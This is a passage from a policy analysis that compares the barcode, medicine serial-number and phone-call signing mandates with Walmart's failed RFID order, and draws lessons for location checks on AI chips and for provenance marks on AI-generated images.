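The Secretary could achieve the same result more easily than with a waiver by accepting an owner's statement from nearly every company, leaving out the reporting requirement that the June version makes optional, or issuing the rule late. The bill sets deadlines for the department but no penalty for missing them. Walmart likewise faced no penalty for equipping five distribution centres instead of 13. A waiver would at least alert Congress. A final rule that accepted unaudited statements from the riskiest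 buyers would meet the deadline but could leave the smugglers' route open.

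## Compare with tagging mandates that took hold

Walmart's order may have failed for reasons that apply to any tagging scheme, or only for reasons specific to radio tags on cartons. Three other American schemes help distinguish these possibilities: grocery barcodes, serial numbers on prescription medicines, and digital signatures on phone calls. Under each, companies mark things largely for the benefit of others, and all three are still in use.

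| Scheme | Who pays | Who had to act first | Whether the mark survives handling | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart's pallet and case tags, 2003 | Suppliers, for the tags | Suppliers | Usually | About 600 of 61,000 suppliers in 2007, largely lapsed by 2009 |
| Grocery barcode, 1974 | Manufacturers for labels, shops for scanners | Manufacturers | Yes | On more than 90% of grocery products by 1980 |
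| Medicine serial numbers, 2013 law | Every company that handles the medicine | Manufacturers | Yes, but small pharmacies struggle with the data that goes with it | Small pharmacies exempt until November 2027 |
| Signed phone calls, 2019 law | Phone companies | The caller's phone company | No, if the call crosses an older network | 54.8% of calls arrived signed in August 2026 |

### Barcodes on groceries

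The barcode began as a voluntary agreement within the grocery trade. Early scanner makers each worked with a different supermarket chain. Sylvania and Stop & Shop tested a scanner that used incandescent light, while RCA offered Kroger a laser that read a bull's-eye symbol, according to a history by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Without a standard product code, a soup maker might have had to print a different symbol for every chain.

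*Upstream, Downstream* (Basker and Simcoe, 2020), an economic study of the barcode's spread, explains that this prospect helped bring manufacturers into the scheme. The planners expected shops to get most of the benefit and suppliers to bear much of the cost, the same mismatch that Walmart's suppliers later faced. But manufacturers, wholesalers and shops designed the barcode together, and one symbol would work for all of a manufacturer's customers.

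To use barcodes, a manufacturer paid a one-time fee for its own number, ranging from a couple of hundred dollars to more than $10,000 depending on its revenue. That number covered up to 100,000 products. The manufacturer also had to redesign its labels and sometimes buy equipment that could print sharp enough bars. After that, each additional barcode cost almost nothing. Shops paid much more, with an early scanning system for a supermarket with several checkouts costing about $300,000 in 1982 dollars.

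Manufacturers therefore adopted barcodes much faster than shops adopted scanners. By mid-1975, a year after the first scanner went into a Marsh supermarket, half of the items in a supermarket by volume carried barcodes, but only 30 stores were scanning them. A year later 4,412 manufacturers had registered and shops had installed 78 scanners. The planners thought the system needed barcodes on 75 per cent of grocery labels and scanners in 8,000 supermarkets to reach critical mass. Manufacturers had passed the label target by 1980, and shops passed the scanner target by about 1984, when 10,000 had scanners, still only 8 per cent of American grocery stores.

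Walmart's order had largely lapsed after six years, but few shops used the barcode at the same age, so a slow start is weak evidence that a tagging scheme will fail. Waiting was far more expensive for Walmart's suppliers than for those using barcodes. Once a soup maker had changed its label, it could leave the barcode there for a decade at no further expense while shops decided whether to use it. In 2005 Walmart's suppliers paid 20 cents or more for every carton they tagged, so each year without enough readers cost them as much as the year before.

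Basker and Simcoe also tested whether barcode registration by manufacturers and scanner adoption by shops encouraged each other, using records of about 779,300 manufacturing firms from 1975 to 1992. They had no full record of which shops owned scanners. As an indirect sign, they measured, for each firm, how many manufacturers in other industries that sold through the same kinds of shop had registered for barcodes. For a maker of tinned fruit, these included makers of salad dressing and tobacco.

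Where that share was 12 percentage points higher, a firm's chance of registering in a given year was about twice as high, at 0.67 per cent compared with 0.34 per cent. Allowing for lasting differences between industries reduced the effect by about 30 per cent. Registrations by other manufacturers in the same postal area made no difference, so the firms were probably responding to shops with scanners rather than copying their neighbours.

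Orders from powerful buyers came later. Kmart required a barcode on every item of clothing from 1983, and Walmart did the same from 1987. Walmart had power over its suppliers in both 1987 and 2003, but only the 1987 order lasted. By 1987 the standard was more than a decade old, other shops could read the symbol, and clothing makers only had to join a system that already worked.

Suppliers also gained from joining. Manufacturers' employment rose by about 10 per cent in the year they registered and by another 10 per cent over the next two years. Basker and Simcoe think that part of this rise came from firms that were already growing, and part from business that retailers took away from suppliers without barcodes. Business moved from one supplier to another would be no gain to manufacturers as a whole, but it gave each of them a reason not to register later than its competitors.

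### Serial numbers on medicines

Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, each package of prescription medicine carries its own identifier, made up of product, serial and lot numbers and an expiry date. Manufacturers put it in a two-dimensional barcode, according to *DSCSA Final Compliance Deadline for Small Dispensers*, a guide by the compliance vendor Freyr Solutions. The code can distinguish two identical packets, as a radio tag can, and costs about as little as a grocery barcode. A worker has to point a scanner at each packet, but this matters less for a tray of medicines than for a pallet of soup.

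The more difficult duty is exchanging electronic records for every package. Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies each have to pay for a system that can read the others' files. The last and most demanding stage was due in November 2023, ten years after the law passed, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) postponed it after hearing from pharmacy organisations, according to *FDA again delays Drug Supply Chain Security Act enforcement* in Becker's Hospital Review.

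The FDA first gave the whole industry more time, then set separate dates. Its *Waivers and Exemptions Beyond Stabilization Period* lists most of those dates.

| Company | Exempt until |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | 27 May 2025 |
| Wholesalers | 27 August 2025 |
| Pharmacies with 26 or more full-time employees | 27 November 2025 |
| Smaller pharmacies | 27 November 2026, later extended to 27 November 2027 |

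These dates follow the order in which medicine moves from factory to patient. A wholesaler can test its system properly only with records that manufacturers already send, and a pharmacy likewise needs records from its wholesalers. Walmart did not sequence its suppliers' dates this way, and its own distribution centres fell behind.

The latest extension covers pharmacies whose owner has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians. These pharmacies have fewer resources to build or buy the necessary systems, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026). FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* says the extra year allows time to finish an assessment of these pharmacies, publish it for comment and hold a public meeting. Pharmacies do not have to tell the FDA that they are using the exemption, so the agency had to ask small pharmacies to complete a survey by 22 September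 2026 to learn about their progress.

If the latest date holds, the scheme will be complete 14 years after Congress passed the law. Unlike Walmart, the FDA announced every new date in public and narrowed the exempt group from the whole industry to the small pharmacies alone, although the latest delay excused those pharmacies again. The remaining gap is a weakness, because a dealer in stolen or counterfeit medicine has reason to seek buyers among pharmacies that do not yet have to check. But a manufacturer that installed its system in 2025 did not waste the money, since its wholesalers and the larger pharmacies had to use the records within six months.

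Location checks on chips could follow the same order. Rehman points out that the deadlines in the Chip Security Act are upper limits, so the Commerce Department could move faster. It could require checks from chip designers and the largest cloud companies first, and give small owners the rest of the year.

### Signatures on phone calls

Fraudsters often fake the number shown to the person they are calling. Robocalls, which are automated calls with recorded or artificial voices, cost the American economy an estimated $13.5 billion in 2020, according to *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), a proposal by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies. In December 2019 Congress passed a law that required phone companies to sign their calls by 30 June 2021, using a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN.

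The caller's phone company adds a signed statement to the message that sets up the call, giving the company's name, the calling number and a rating of A, B or C. An A means that the company vouches for its customer's identity and right to use the number. A company that only passes on a call can give it only a C. The recipient's phone company checks the signature with a public key and can use the rating when deciding whether to block the call or label it as suspicious. The statement can still be false, as a signed manifest can.

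The phone companies bear the cost, paying the scheme's governing body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), between $450 and $97,500 a year. Companies between those limits pay about $27 per million dollars of revenue. More than 1,900 companies had taken part by the end of 2025, according to the authority's annual report (STI-GA, 2026).

The signature travels in a part of the message that exists only on internet-based phone networks, so a call loses its signature when it crosses an older network. Even a call between two modern phone companies can lose it, because companies often route calls along the cheapest path, which may include an old exchange.

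The resulting losses are large. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, measures the share of calls that still have a signature when they reach its customers. That share fell from 49 per cent in October 2024 to 38 per cent in September 2025, according to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). By August 2026 it had risen to a record 54.8 per cent, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TNS (2026), another vendor, found signatures on about 85 per cent of the traffic that the seven largest phone companies exchange, but on about 20 per cent for smaller companies.

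The number of participants was a poor guide to these results. More than 550 companies joined in 2025, most between June and September, after the FCC stopped letting companies use someone else's certificate. But the share of calls that arrived signed was lowest in September.

Congress exempted older networks, with no fixed end date, until a suitable way of signing their calls is "reasonably available". TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) raised the possibility that some companies were exploiting this by deliberately routing signed calls through old networks to "launder their identity". ACA International, a trade association, told the FCC that scammers do this. Neither has proved how common it is, and routing calls that way to save money would have the same effect.

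In 2020 the FCC declined to stop companies from sending calls over old networks when a modern route was available, because the scheme was new and it did not want to interfere with routing. In May 2026 it proposed three changes that depend on one another:

- Companies could no longer deliberately choose a route that loses the signature when they are able to use one that keeps it.
- Companies in the middle of a call's path would have to sign calls that reach them from older networks.
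- Companies would have to block unsigned calls that reach them directly over a modern network, except for emergency and other public safety calls.

The third change on its own would push dishonest companies towards the old networks, a danger the FCC raises. Phone companies also could not block every unsigned call today without cutting off about 45 per cent of the calls in TransNexus's data.

A second problem, unrelated to old equipment, is that faked calls and robocalls can get an A rating. TNS found that 17 per cent of the calls it had confirmed as faked carried an A. TransNexus found that 71 per cent of calls signed by the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls had an A. An A now indicates that a call is less likely to be a nuisance, but not that it can be trusted. In August 2026, 1.6 per cent of A-rated calls were robocalls, compared with 7.8 per cent of C-rated ones.

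The FCC can punish a company by removing it from a public database. Phone companies may accept calls directly only from companies listed in this database, which has more than 11,000 entries, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). In December 2024 the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 entries, but this affected few of the companies that sign calls. STI-GA found 52 possible matches among its members, and only seven faced losing the right to sign by the end of 2025. Some of the others had a second entry under an affiliate's name, and some quickly filed again. The scheme also suspended 99 members in 2025 for not paying their fees.

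### Reluctant suppliers and determined smugglers

Walmart's suppliers tagged as little as they could to save money, but unlike forgers and smugglers, they had no reason to pass one thing off as another. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

This difference weakens the retail lessons about money. A higher wholesale price could have persuaded a soup maker to pay for tags, but no discount will persuade a smuggler to report where his chips are. Voluntary uptake is also a weaker sign of success, because if 95 per cent of phone companies signed every call honestly, the scammers would move to the other 5 per cent.

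The lesson about coverage still applies and matters more. If scammers never signed their calls, an unsigned call at the present signing rate of 54.8 per cent would have only 2.2 times the usual odds of being fake. Somebody also still needs to act on a reading. Retail offers no guidance on false tags, because nobody gained by making them. Phone calls are the better precedent for that problem. Scammers sought the A rating because phone companies trusted it, and forgers will have the same reason to seek a camera's signature once viewers trust it, as the Nikon case suggests.

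A rule that relies on signatures therefore needs a quick way to revoke a company's right to sign, and the revocation should extend to its affiliates. For chips, the closest counterpart to an A rating is the owner's statement, because the company vouching for the chips may be the one that moved them. The Commerce Department should audit a random sample of these statements from the start, before smugglers learn which companies it trusts.

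### A free mark and an expensive chip

Signing another picture costs almost nothing, so the retail lessons about tag prices do not apply to media, and the barcode is a better guide. Manufacturers had put barcodes on more than 90 per cent of grocery products when very few shops could scan them. Similarly, AI generators will probably mark most of their output long before most viewers see a label, and that delay would not prove that marking had failed.

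The lesson about who gains still applies, and it makes success like the barcode's less certain for media. Shops eventually paid $300,000 for scanners because they expected most of the benefit. A platform gains little from reading manifests. Without a duty like California's, it could put off building its half of the system indefinitely, and the free marks would go unread.

Free marking also helps liars. A counterfeiter of radio tags would have had to buy a tag for every fake carton, but someone who tricks an approved camera or editing program into signing a false picture can do it a million times at no extra cost, just as a robocaller can with calls that carry an A, the top caller ID attestation.

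A ping costs at most $12.50 a year for a chip worth at least $35,000, so the complaint that sank case tagging, that the tag cost more than it saved, is weak for chips. Handling the data would still be a cost, as it was with medicines, where small pharmacies were held up by building data systems rather than by printing the code. A small cloud company with 200 chips would likewise find the paperwork expensive, even though the ping is cheap.

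Because chips are expensive, smugglers can also afford to spend more on cheating. A cargo of 1,000 chips is worth $35 million or more, so a smuggler could spend $1 million on defeating the check and lose less than 3 per cent of its value. Nobody would have spent that much to fool a tag reader about a pallet of jeans. A test should therefore include skilled people whom the government pays to cheat, as well as the hardest goods, which is the lesson from retail.

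### Few chip makers and countless image makers

Barcode scanners were not worth buying until thousands of manufacturers had put barcodes on their products. Most advanced AI chips come from Nvidia, which can put a signing key in each of its chips without waiting for other companies, so most of this problem disappears at the start of the chain. Coordination is still a problem in the middle, because the chips then pass through distributors, server makers and resellers, much as signed calls pass through old telephone exchanges.

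The closest parallel with phone networks is old equipment. Nvidia's signed daily check does not cover the H100. If a rule exempts older chips without an end date, smugglers will prefer them. Phone companies kept an open-ended exemption for old networks, and five years after the deadline those networks still account for many of the missing signatures. The Commerce Department could avoid this by requiring inspections of chips that cannot sign.

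The retail record understates how hard it is to find people who don't comply with a marking rule for media. Walmart knew all 61,000 of its suppliers by name, and the FCC has a list of the companies that carry calls, but nobody has a list of everyone who can make a picture. Anyone can download an image generator and run it without marking the images. The lessons about duties, deadlines and penalties still apply to the large generators and platforms, because a regulator can identify and fine them.

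Phone companies' strongest enforcement tool is refusing calls from any company that is not on the FCC's list, which a legitimate company can join by filing some forms. A similar rule for images would do harm. A platform that refused every picture without an approved signature would keep out many forgeries, but it would also refuse most of today's genuine photographs, including those taken by a witness who removed her name for her own safety.
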